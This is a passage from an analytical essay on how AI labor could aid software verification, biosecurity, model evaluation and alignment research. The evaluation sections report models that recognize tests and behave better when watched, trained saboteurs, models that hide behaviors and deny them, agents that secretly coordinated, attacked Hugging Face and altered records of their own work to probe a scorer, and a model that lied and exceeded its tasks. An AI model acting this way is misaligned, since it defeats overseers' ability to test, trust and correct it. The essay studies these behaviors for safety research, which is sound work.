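These guarantees are much narrower than seL4's, so the project did not do the equivalent of 123 times 20 years of work. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification says. The new proofs cover small test programs built from each library. A typical proof shows that one of these programs, running as a single thread on a RISC-V chip, can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A memory error occurs when a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't.

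Within those limits, and as long as the assumptions hold, even an attacker with a thousand times as much AI labor couldn't find an input that breaks the guarantee. But it doesn't cover larger inputs, code that the test program never runs, programs that do several things at once, or versions of the library built for other kinds of chip, including the x86 chips in most servers and many personal computers. It also covers only memory errors, so a library that checks passwords could satisfy the theorem and still accept the wrong password.

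Some of these gaps are closing. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents what he believes is the first published machine-checked proof covering everything a complete x86 program does when it runs on Linux. Like Claude's proofs for the libraries, it is about the finished machine code, so it holds even if the compiler, which translates human-readable code into machine code, has bugs.

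A verified program also depends on software that its proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of zlib, a data compression library, and finding a memory error in the Lean runtime, which the program needed to run. The proof about zlib was still valid, but it didn't protect users of the whole system from that error.

Choosing the right property to prove is harder to automate than proving it. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude describe one of the company's software tools in formal languages and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a few short prompts. They consider this a very good way to find bugs, but say it doesn't yet establish that the code is correct. They argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the difficult work becomes deciding what to prove and which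 assumptions to make.

Verification would scale best for properties that nearly every program should have. Freedom from memory errors is one, so people can state it once and let agents prove it for thousands of libraries in parallel. Properties specific to one program will still take human time, because someone at a hospital, for example, has to decide what its record system should allow each nurse to see. Maintainers and users also have to adopt the verified version, and each later change to the code needs a new proof.

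### Which systems to protect

The return on more labor also depends on what the software protects. In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Chaver, of Coefficient Giving, argues that critical infrastructure is important but already gets a fair amount of attention, with an estimated 150 to 200 people working on it. She estimates that about 120 people, perhaps the equivalent of 40 to 60 working full-time, have made significant contributions to five problems in securing AI itself. These include preventing the theft of AI models, using AI labor safely when nobody can be sure of its aims, and detecting AI systems that run without permission. She calls her investigation shallow, and headcounts are weak evidence of how much AI labor each problem gets. But if she is roughly right, another unit of labor may add more safety on these five problems than in a field where thousands of reports are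 already waiting.

AI companies are also well placed to use that labor because they own the systems concerned. They can approve and install patches themselves, as Anthropic did with its internal issues, without waiting for volunteers or customers. However, the agents doing the work might one day try to escape the controls they are repairing. People can check demonstrations and proofs without trusting the agents, but checking the flaws an agent reports would not reveal any it had found and left out.

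## Biosecurity

AI labor can do much of the biosecurity work that takes place on a computer, but little of the work in laboratories, hospitals and factories, which provides a large part of the protection. A software company can test a new patch within minutes on the same computers used to write it, whereas a new vaccine has to go through tests in cells, animals and people before anyone knows whether it works, and then factories have to make it.

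When Cotra talks about AI for biodefense, she refers to a plan by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs Coefficient Giving's biosecurity program. He set it out in *The Four Pillars* (2025) as a backup in case prevention fails. Nobody can list every pathogen an attacker might build, so preparing a drug or vaccine for each known threat will leave gaps. But a pathogen can enter the body by only a few routes, and one that causes a catastrophe has to spread widely, which makes it detectable. The plan therefore relies mostly on defenses that work against any pathogen.

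| Part of the plan | Target | Estimated cost | Where AI labor could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment | 30 million respirators for critical workers in the US | Under $500 million | Cheaper designs, supply planning |
| Clean air and surfaces | A guide that lets ordinary people protect a building within two weeks | $5–10 million a year | Adapting the guide to each building |
| Detection | Recognizing any new pathogen at least a month before most people would have caught it | Under about $100 million a year | Analyzing genetic data |
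| Vaccines and treatments | Producing them once the threat is known | No estimate | Designing candidates |

Snyder-Beattie thinks equipment, clean air and detection could provide widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. According to 80,000 Hours, his team believes the whole plan could at least halve the risk of the worst biological catastrophes. These are the planners' own estimates, and 2027 is now very close.

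The next table rates the plan's main tasks and DNA order screening, which is part of prevention. Like the cyber defense ratings, these are rough judgments.

| Task | Checkability | Parallelism | What more AI labor adds | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen DNA orders | High for known threats, low for new ones | High: each order is separate | A lot, at suppliers that screen | High: it has to be in place before an attack |
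| Analyze sequencing data | Medium: real outbreaks are rare | High: each sample is separate | A fair amount, until samples run short | High: infections may double in days |
| Design vaccines and treatments | Low without a laboratory | High | Little once laboratories have a backlog, unless it improves their choices | Medium: some of it has to wait for the threat |
| Plan supply chains | Medium: simulations miss some problems | Medium | Little after the first good plan | High: production waits for it |
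| Run laboratory tests | Medium: results in cells may not hold in people | Medium: equipment and staff are scarce | Some, where machines do the tests | High |
| Run clinical trials | High, but slow | Low: each stage waits for the last | Very little | High: the lead time is long |
| Build factories and stockpiles | High: people can test and count the products | Medium | Very little | Highest: the work has to finish before an outbreak |
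| Clean the air in buildings | High: instruments can count particles | High, given enough people and materials | Some, for planning and advice | High |

Biosecurity tasks need separate ranks, because DNA screening suits AI labor about as well as the search for software flaws does, while clinical trials hardly suit it. A funder who gave the whole field a medium score would put too little AI labor into screening and too much into trials. A physical task can also be easy to check and still suit AI labor poorly. For example, a technician can measure how well a respirator fits in a few minutes, but AI agents can't manufacture the respirator, however many of them there are.

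### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers, and a screening tool compares each order with sequences known to be dangerous. Longterm Wiki's *Biosecurity Interventions* describes two organizations that offer suppliers free tools. SecureDNA uses cryptography in its screening, and IBBIS, a Swiss foundation launched in 2024, develops open-source software.

Developers can test a tool that screens for dangerous biological sequences by running it on sequences that experts have already classified and counting how many dangerous ones it misses and how many harmless ones it flags. The test is quick and automatic, so AI agents can improve the tool in small steps, as they do with other software.

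Harmless orders that the tool flags take up experts' time. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 harmless orders and the tool flags 1 percent of them. At half an hour each, reviewing the 1,000 flagged orders would take 500 hours. AI agents could gather the relevant research and the customer's records beforehand. If this cut the expert's time to six minutes an order, the review would take 100 hours, and a person would still make each decision.

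Testing a tool on known sequences can't show how well it would recognize a new threat, and creating new threats for the test would itself be dangerous. Snyder-Beattie is optimistic about defenders' chances in the long run, arguing that AI able to redesign pathogens to evade screening should be equally able to do the screening, and that recognizing something dangerous should be easier than creating it. But this assumes that checking is generally easier than producing, which Wentworth disputes. An attacker needs only one sequence that the tool misjudges, so the tool has to judge every order correctly without blocking ordinary research. Snyder-Beattie's argument also assumes that somebody pays for a dedicated defensive effort.

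Free tools remove one reason for a supplier not to screen, but they can't make an unwilling supplier use them.

### Watching for outbreaks

Detection has to work even when nobody seems ill, because a pathogen might spread for a long time before it causes serious symptoms. The leading method is metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of looking for particular pathogens. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project of the nonprofit SecureBio, does this with wastewater.

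Snyder-Beattie's target assumes that infections double every three days. At that rate, a disease that has infected 0.1 percent of people would reach nearly everyone in about a month, after ten more doublings, so the system has to detect it by the time it reaches 0.1 percent. A week's delay in the analysis would let infections grow about fivefold. AI agents can reduce that delay by examining many samples at once and investigating anything unusual as soon as it appears. They can't speed up sample collection or find a pathogen in a city that collects no samples.

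Developers can test pathogen-detection software on data from past outbreaks, or add artificial signals to ordinary data and see whether the software finds them. But real threats are so rare that even an accurate system will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one sample in 100,000 contains a dangerous new pathogen, and the system flags 99 percent of those samples and 0.1 percent of the rest. Only about one alarm in a hundred would then be real. AI labor is useful for investigating the alarms, for instance by checking whether the same sequence is becoming more common elsewhere. A government would still want a laboratory to confirm the finding before closing airports.

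Once an outbreak is detected, cheap AI labor could make new responses practical. Forethought suggests contact-tracing apps that process detailed information about each person and give individual advice, which would take too many people to do by hand. However, users would have to trust the app with that information.

### Designing and testing vaccines and treatments

An AI system can design thousands of candidate vaccines and estimate how each might behave. These estimates are proxies, and only experiments can show how good they are. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, points out that biomedical tests are slow and costly, and each gives only part of the answer. A treatment may work in cells but fail in animals, or work in animals but harm people.

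Design took up little of the time needed to develop Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. The company settled on the design within about two days of getting the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, so faster design could have saved only about two days. US regulators authorized the vaccine in December, after months of testing.

A survey suggests that testing is now slowing other sciences too. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 percent said it had shrunk. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. According to Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, 24 percent named physical experiments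 and data collection as their main constraint, more than named any other.

Checking AI's output for mistakes also uses up some of the time it saves. Nearly half of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time on checking. According to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble's (2026) interview with Codreanu, the share is highest in health and the life sciences. In these fields, checking a prediction often means doing the experiment.

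The survey is limited as evidence about biosecurity because it covers many fields. Hall also notes, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that the researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not examine the quality of the untested hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. If most were poor, a longer backlog would matter less.

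Sina gives an example of what happens when only the early stages speed up. A research group proposes 10 candidates a month and can test 8. AI raises the number of proposals to 100 a month, but the laboratory can test only 10. Proposals increase tenfold while tests increase by only 25 percent, leaving 90 candidates a month untested.

AI labor can still help by improving the choice of candidates. Suppose 10 of the 100 candidates would work. If the group tests 10 at random, it will find one working candidate on average. If an AI system can narrow the 100 to 20 that include five of the working ones, testing 10 of those at random will find 2.5 on average. Testing 10 chosen at random from 1,000 candidates of the same quality as the original 100 would still find only one on average. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) recommends choosing by plausibility, cost and how much a result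 would reduce uncertainty. In biosecurity, a cheap test that rules out a whole family of designs might therefore be worth running before an expensive test of the most promising one.

An AI-led search can find a new enzyme system without establishing what the system does. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had discovered such a system with only high-level direction from scientists. About 950 agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours. They identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 for further study, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). One resembled CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. The company's experts did not know what the new system does, according to Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its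 A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, and its function was still unknown in early October. Credit for the finding is also disputed. A researcher formerly at the University of Copenhagen called it essentially the same as unpublished work that the team there had shared with Claude, according to Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' transcripts.

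The agents did about 20,000 agent-hours of work in less than a day. They might find more candidates with another 20,000, but someone has to do experiments to learn what any candidate does.

AI may also influence which problems scientists choose. About half of the scientists in the survey said it encouraged them to take on safer, more incremental projects. In biosecurity, this could draw effort toward well-studied pathogens with plentiful data and away from the unfamiliar threats that worry Snyder-Beattie most.

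### How far automated laboratories help

If AI systems could run experiments themselves, laboratories could test more candidates. Anthropic has built a biology laboratory where its scientists test Claude's hypotheses. According to Sina, the company has also tried connecting its models to robotic arms and liquid-handling machines. In July 2026, the US National Science Foundation gave Northwestern University $20 million for a laboratory that researchers can use remotely. Researchers will describe what they want a protein to do, AI will design candidates, and machines will make and test them. The results will go back to the AI for another round.

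The Northwestern project plans to make and study more than 300,000 proteins in four years, or about 200 a day. That would greatly ease the shortage for standardized tests that machines can repeat. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories still handle a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that animal work is much harder to automate. Existing automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive.

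Suppose a vaccine needs one month of design, five months of laboratory tests and twelve months of clinical trials. AI that made the design instant would cut the total from 18 months to 17. Also automating the laboratory tests so that they took one month would cut it to 13. Speeding up these two steps further could not bring the total below the twelve months needed for trials, as in Amdahl's law.

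Governments can also shorten the wait by agreeing on trial procedures and choosing hospitals before an outbreak, and by paying factories to start production before the trials end, as the US government did in 2020. AI agents could draft the procedures, but officials have to approve them and accept the risk of paying for doses that nobody can use.

### Protective equipment and clean air

Respirators could protect people while they wait for a vaccine. Snyder-Beattie favors reusable rubber ones, which cost less than $50 and typically let through no more than 1 percent of particles. They can last more than ten years in storage, and people can use one for six months without changing the filters. If an infected person and someone nearby both wear respirators that filter air in both directions, only about one particle in 10,000 passes between them. He cites estimates that protecting 12 to 45 million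 US workers would be enough to keep power, water, hospitals and other essential services running.

The $500 million budget for 30 million respirators depends on making them more cheaply, for about $17 each. At $50 each, they would cost $1.5 billion. Some overseas manufacturers say they can make them for less than $5, so that price may be realistic. AI agents could compare suppliers and look for cheaper designs, but people would have to test the samples.

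Attackers can gain less from extra AI labor against defenses such as respirators than against screening, because a screening tool has to recognize the threat, while a filter removes particles regardless of which pathogen they carry. A stockpile of respirators may therefore stay useful as AI improves. But people have to wear them properly, and they need safe places to take them off to eat and sleep.

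In most outbreaks, isolation could provide such places. Mirror bacteria would be the hardest case. These hypothetical organisms, built from mirror images of the molecules in natural bacteria, might persist in soil and dust. Snyder-Beattie is less confident that ordinary rubber respirators would be enough against them, and people would also need clean air indoors. He wants researchers to investigate ultraviolet light, disinfecting vapors and filters that people could improvise from household materials.

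One proposal is a guidebook or AI assistant that would help people turn an ordinary building into a protected space within two weeks. The test would be to give it to a randomly selected group and measure whether their building kept out 99.9 to 99.999 percent of pathogens in the environment. An AI assistant could adapt its advice to millions of different buildings at once, which no team of human engineers could do. But it would have to work during power cuts and internet failures, and the materials would have to be available nearby.

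Cotra told 80,000 Hours that robots might eventually do much of the manufacturing, which would let AI labor help with stockpiles too. Until then, stockpiling mostly needs money and people. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the foundation's biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and to more than $150 million so far in 2026. The foundation has also simplified its approval process, so a typical grant now needs only one person's agreement besides that of the grantmaker who investigated it. But it says its main constraint is its own shortage of staff, and that the organizations it funds need time to hire and expand. It therefore values money today more than money in two years.

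## Model evaluation

Testing an AI model doesn't require a laboratory or factory. Testers can run thousands of copies of the model at once and have an AI system write the tests, hold the conversations and grade the results. AI labor can therefore produce a huge amount of evaluation work, but determining what the results prove is much harder.

Model evaluation includes three kinds of work. Ability tests measure what a model can do at its best, such as breaking into a computer network. Propensity evaluations measure what it tends to do, such as whether it admits its mistakes. Red-teaming is a search for situations, however unusual, in which the model behaves badly. A propensity evaluation for lying might put a model in 500 ordinary office situations and find that it lies in 2 percent of them. A red-teamer would keep changing the situation until the model lied, then look for another way to make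 it lie.

### Counting failures and designing tests

Hobbhahn, who proposed the staged grants, thinks red-teaming is easier to scale up than evaluation design because red-teaming agents can work to increase the number of serious failures they find. A method that finds 40 confirmed failures is better at finding them than one that finds 10 for the same money. Evaluation designers have no comparable measure, because if one test finds that a model lies 2 percent of the time and another finds 20 percent, the figures don't show which test is better. Someone has to judge whether the scenarios are realistic and whether they measure lying or something else, such as confusion.

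The ratings below apply this argument to the main tasks. They are rough, and the evidence for them comes later in the section.

| Task | Checkability | Parallelism | What more AI labor adds | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose which dangers to test for | Low: experts have to judge | Low | Little | High: the tests depend on it |
| Build ability tests | Medium: programs can score answers, but people judge what the scores mean | High | A fair amount, since old tests wear out | High |
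| Build tendency tests | Low to medium: realism and validity need judgment | High | Some, until people run out of time to judge | High |
| Red-team a model | High for a failure, low for a clean result | High | A lot, unless the model recognizes tests | Highest: results have to arrive before release |
| Grade transcripts | Medium: people can check a sample | High | A lot | High |

Counting failures also takes some judgment about which ones are distinct, since forty ways of getting a model to flatter a user may all be instances of the same failure.

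Agents have had some success at designing tests too. In 2025, Anthropic built an agent that writes a test for any behavior a researcher names. The company tried it on models that had been trained to show particular behaviors, and the agent's test distinguished the altered model from a normal one in 88 percent of runs. Most of the failures involved subtle or rare behaviors. But the researchers could check the tests only because they already knew which behaviors the models had been trained to show, and nobody has that knowledge about a new model.

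To test models' tendencies, Hobbhahn suggests pairing each situation in a library of realistic situations with each item on a list of feared failures. A thousand situations and fifty failures would give 50,000 scenarios for agents to build. In his earlier essay, *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, he imagines agents continuously improving a million complex scenarios while people decide which dangers to test for. He considers this a narrower skill than AI research in general, so AI might master it at least one model generation sooner.

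He expects ability tests to be harder to automate. A weak model can write a scenario that tempts a stronger one to lie, but it may struggle to write a problem that only the stronger one can solve. One possible solution is to use problems whose answers a program can check, even if no existing system can find those answers.

### How an automated audit works

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source program that uses AI models to audit other AI models. An audit has five steps:

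1. A researcher describes in ordinary language what to investigate, such as whether a model will report its employer's wrongdoing.
2. An AI model called the auditor invents a situation and plays the other parts in it, including the user and any software the tested model operates.
3. The tested model responds, and the auditor adapts. It can also go back to an earlier point and try something else.
4. Another AI model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for deception, flattery and other bad behavior.
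5. People read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

Petri runs many audits in parallel, and a researcher can test a new idea with a few minutes' work. For the first release, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 scenario descriptions, called seed instructions. Some models tried to report a company's wrongdoing to outsiders, so the researchers changed the scenario one detail at a time. The models did this less often when they had less freedom to act or when the company's leaders were not involved. Some did it even when the "wrongdoing" was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggested that the models might be following familiar stories more than trying to prevent harm.

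An audit's success can depend on the people who read the transcripts at the end. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide it. They mixed these with two harmless versions and ran Anthropic's internal version of Petri on all five, producing about 2,100 transcripts. The automated report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Bowman, who did not know which models were which, then read some of the highest-scoring transcripts and correctly identified all five models within two hours.

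The judge had scored nearly all the incriminating transcripts correctly, but the average scores didn't reveal them because all five models often misbehaved in other ways. If the harmless versions had behaved as well as Anthropic's released models, the averages alone would have been enough to identify the saboteurs. The audit needed only a little human review, but two saboteurs would have passed without that review.

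Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It has since handed the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that others can trust that the results are independent. Petri's third version can use a separate tool, Bloom, to examine a single behavior in more depth.

### What a clean audit proves

If a model deletes the wrong files during an audit and then lies about it, anyone can read the transcript and confirm what happened. Researchers can investigate the failure regardless of the model's average score. But as with software bugs, finding no failures doesn't prove there are none.

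Suppose 2,100 audits of a model find no misbehavior. If the model misbehaved in one situation out of 700, the chance of finding none would be only about 5 percent, so the true rate is probably lower. But at a rate of one in 700, a model that handles ten million tasks would misbehave about 14,000 times. Ten times as many audits, if they also found no misbehavior, would lower the upper limit on the rate to one in 7,000, which is a good use of plentiful AI labor. The calculation assumes that the audits are a fair sample of real use and that the judge recognizes every failure.

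Auditors miss many failures even when they know there is something to find. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviors, such as secret political loyalties, and to deny them when asked. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behavior about 37 percent of the time, even with up to ten guesses. With the best tools, it succeeded just over half the time. One model gave glowing feedback to Anthropic's researchers but behaved normally with everyone else, so an investigator who never posed as an Anthropic researcher would see only normal behavior.

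Better tools helped less than they should have, because the agents often used a good tool only a few times or failed to recognize the evidence it produced. More labor can help with this. In Anthropic's 2025 work, a single agent found a model's hidden goal 13 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for many agents working in parallel and pooling their findings.

Suppose people think there is a 10 percent chance that a new model has a serious hidden behavior. If an auditor catches such behavior half the time and never raises false alarms, a clean report lowers the chance only to about 5 percent. If the auditor catches it 95 percent of the time, a clean report lowers the chance to about 0.6 percent.

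### Models that recognize tests

A clean result is even weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested and behaves better because of it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76 percent of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, 89 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The newest model from each of the three main companies did better than its predecessors.

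Suppose a model behaves well in all 2,100 audits but recognizes 90 percent of them as tests. Only the other 210 are evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it, so the upper limit on its rate of misbehavior in that situation rises from one in 700 to one in 70. If the model recognizes every audit, running more of the same kind adds no evidence about that behavior.

Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognize tests when asked, but this does not show that models act on that recognition. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39 percent of its other episodes. But suspicion did not consistently change the outcome. In one episode, a model considered whether it was being tested on refusing a dangerous instruction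 to pour something, decided that the test "probably wants the pour done", and poured.

Other experiments have added or removed thoughts about being tested in models' written reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that this changed how often models acted covertly in one study but had little or no effect on models' answers in another. Anthropic reported significant rates of test recognition in Mythos 5, some of it unspoken, so counting the times a model mentions being tested gives only a minimum for how often it recognizes tests.

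*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that developers should narrow their safety claims when a model behaves differently in tests than in use. It notes that OpenAI trained models to take fewer covert actions. The training reduced these actions in tests but also made the models better at understanding their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from the models recognizing the tests.

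### Making audits more realistic

AI labor can also make tests harder to recognize. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages before the tested model sees them. With this filter and more realistic seed instructions, Claude models showed awareness of being tested about 47 percent less often. But the more realistic scenarios also hid the opportunities to misbehave among ordinary material, and some models missed them, which can make a model look safer.

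Dish, an add-on for Petri 3.0, runs the tested model inside the software it would use in real work. Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* explains that the model gets its real instructions and tools, but the auditor still simulates most of the tool results.

Extra compute also helps make audits more realistic. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the auditor draft several versions of each message. A copy of the tested model criticized the drafts and chose the most realistic. The researchers then paired each audit with a transcript of real use and asked the tested model which seemed more realistic. A model that couldn't tell the difference would choose the audit half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 26 percent of the time, up from 10 percent, and Opus 4.8 chose it 7 percent of the time, up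 from 2 percent.

The method relies on the tested model's honest advice about how to fool it, but a model with hidden aims might recommend changes that leave the test easy to recognize.

For roughly the same compute, the auditor could continue for 235 turns instead of 30 and explore several branches. These longer audits found more bad behavior but were less realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues think they are better for finding failures in current models, which rarely seem to game tests, and that realism matters more to anyone who wants to rely on a clean result.

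Making the audits more realistic also changed which failures appeared. Sonnet 4.6 went along with harmful requests when they were part of routine work, though it had refused when the auditor stated the harm openly. GPT-5.5 looked safer in the realistic audits because they left out the dramatic situations that had led it to take drastic action. Switching to realistic audits might therefore reverse the two models' order in a ranking, even if the models themselves stayed the same.

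### Agents that study their scorer

Agents may also try to learn how a test is scored. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents' hacking ability. Faults in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand the scoring program, not to steal the answers.

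Some agents looked for ways to alter the records of their own work because they wrongly assumed that the scorer would read them. METR found small alterations in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. Trying to pass an ability test, as these agents did, is different from hiding bad tendencies in an alignment audit. But automated audits depend on transcripts, so testers need to prevent agents from accessing the transcripts or the judge.

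The investigation also shows how much people already depend on AI labor to understand what AI agents do. Its three investigators, including Cotra and Greenblatt, had more than a thousand very long transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files to examine, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

### How long tests last and what they decide

Ability tests need frequent replacement because they stop distinguishing between models once all the models get nearly everything right. In July 2025, the best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, was about 5 percent. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). If a test lasts 14 months and its replacement takes seven months to build, work on the replacement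 has to start within seven months of the test's release, and the new test has to be hard enough for models that don't exist yet. Agents that write and check problems could shorten the time needed to build it.

The results also guide some of AI companies' most important decisions. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after alignment tests. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests.

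A company can hold back a model because of a few confirmed failures, without knowing how many others exist. A company that releases one, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra in November, has to rely partly on testers not finding the failures they looked for. Evidence from outside a company's audits can also change its assessment of risk. With its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

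Evaluation is urgent because other uses of AI labor depend on it. A company needs some evidence that a model is trustworthy before it lets thousands of copies patch software or do alignment research. Hobbhahn points out that the order of the tests also matters, so methods for detecting whether a model recognizes that it is being tested should be ready before anyone relies on its alignment test results. He wants companies to build the whole series in advance so they can run it as soon as they finish training a new model.

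## Alignment research

Alignment research includes finding out how to make a model honest after an evaluation shows that it lies to its users. Some alignment research is almost as easy to check as a software patch, but some is harder to check than almost anything in cyber defense, biosecurity or model evaluation, because people can judge the results only by reasoning and debate.

### Three kinds of alignment research

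Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts research by how people can judge the results. In "number-go-up" work, they mainly check whether a measurement improved. For example, researchers might train a model to flatter users less and count how often it still does.

In "normal science", people ask less exact questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means, but they can test the answers by running more experiments or checking the mathematics. One of Carlsmith's examples is the discovery that models trained to write insecure code also behave badly in other ways. Another team can repeat the training, change the code and see whether a proposed explanation still holds.

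"Conceptual research" is work that people have to judge without such a test. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy and futurism. In alignment, it includes theories of what an agent is and overall arguments that a system is safe. The label depends on how people can check the work, however original it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions. A topic can also become testable over time. Researchers could once only speculate about models that pretend to share their developers' aims, but now they can run experiments on them.

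The ratings below are rough judgments.

| Kind of research | Example | Checkability | Parallelism | What more AI labor adds | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number-go-up | Make a model flatter users less | High for the score, lower for safety | High: agents can try many methods at once | A lot, until the score stops tracking safety | Medium: lead times are short, but each new model needs the work |
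| Normal science | Explain why training on insecure code changes other behavior | Medium: further experiments can test an explanation | Medium to high: many experiments are independent | A fair amount, if someone chooses good experiments | High: later methods depend on it |
| Conceptual research | Work out what would make a new kind of system safe | Low: experts disagree | Low: one unsolved problem can hold up the rest | Little without better judgment | Highest: nobody knows the lead time |

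Carlsmith considers experimental alignment research unusually well suited to automated labor compared with other sciences. Researchers can examine every part of a model and run experiments quickly, whereas biologists must wait for cells to grow. The experiments also often need less compute than capabilities research. This advantage would shrink if the danger arose in pretraining, because each experiment might then need its own expensive training run. More AI agents can help a company choose which runs to do, but they can't increase the number it can afford.

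Conceptual research doesn't have to wait for experiments, and Carlsmith already found models decent at philosophy in 2025. Philosophers also often agree on which arguments are good, even when they disagree about the answers. But Carlsmith thinks people have a weak record of judging conceptual research, so an AI system might do it well without anyone being able to tell.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

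In a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested AI labor on number-go-up work. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten alignment failures, one at a time, in small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The work on each failure went as follows:

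1. Four agents surveyed earlier research and wrote instructions for reproducing the methods they found.
2. Five researcher agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. For each method it wanted to try, an agent wrote a short paper before seeing any results, so it couldn't change its reasoning afterwards to fit them.
3. One automated monitor rejected code that used benchmark data or copied the behavior of a stronger model. Another rejected code that didn't match the paper.
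4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and posted the result where all five agents could see it.

A method's score on each benchmark is the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model and a perfect result. If a model is honest on 60 percent of questions before training and 80 percent afterwards, the method has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which rewards methods that change the behavior broadly because it is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closes 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third scores zero, while one that closes 50 percent on all three scores 50 percent.

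| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request disguised by a trick | 67% |
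| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

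The gains carried over to tests the agents had not worked on. Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark per failure from the agents, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on it in all ten cases. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In Petri audits, the trained models behaved better than the untrained ones on almost every failure. But when agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. Adding a different kind of benchmark may therefore improve safety more than adding agents.

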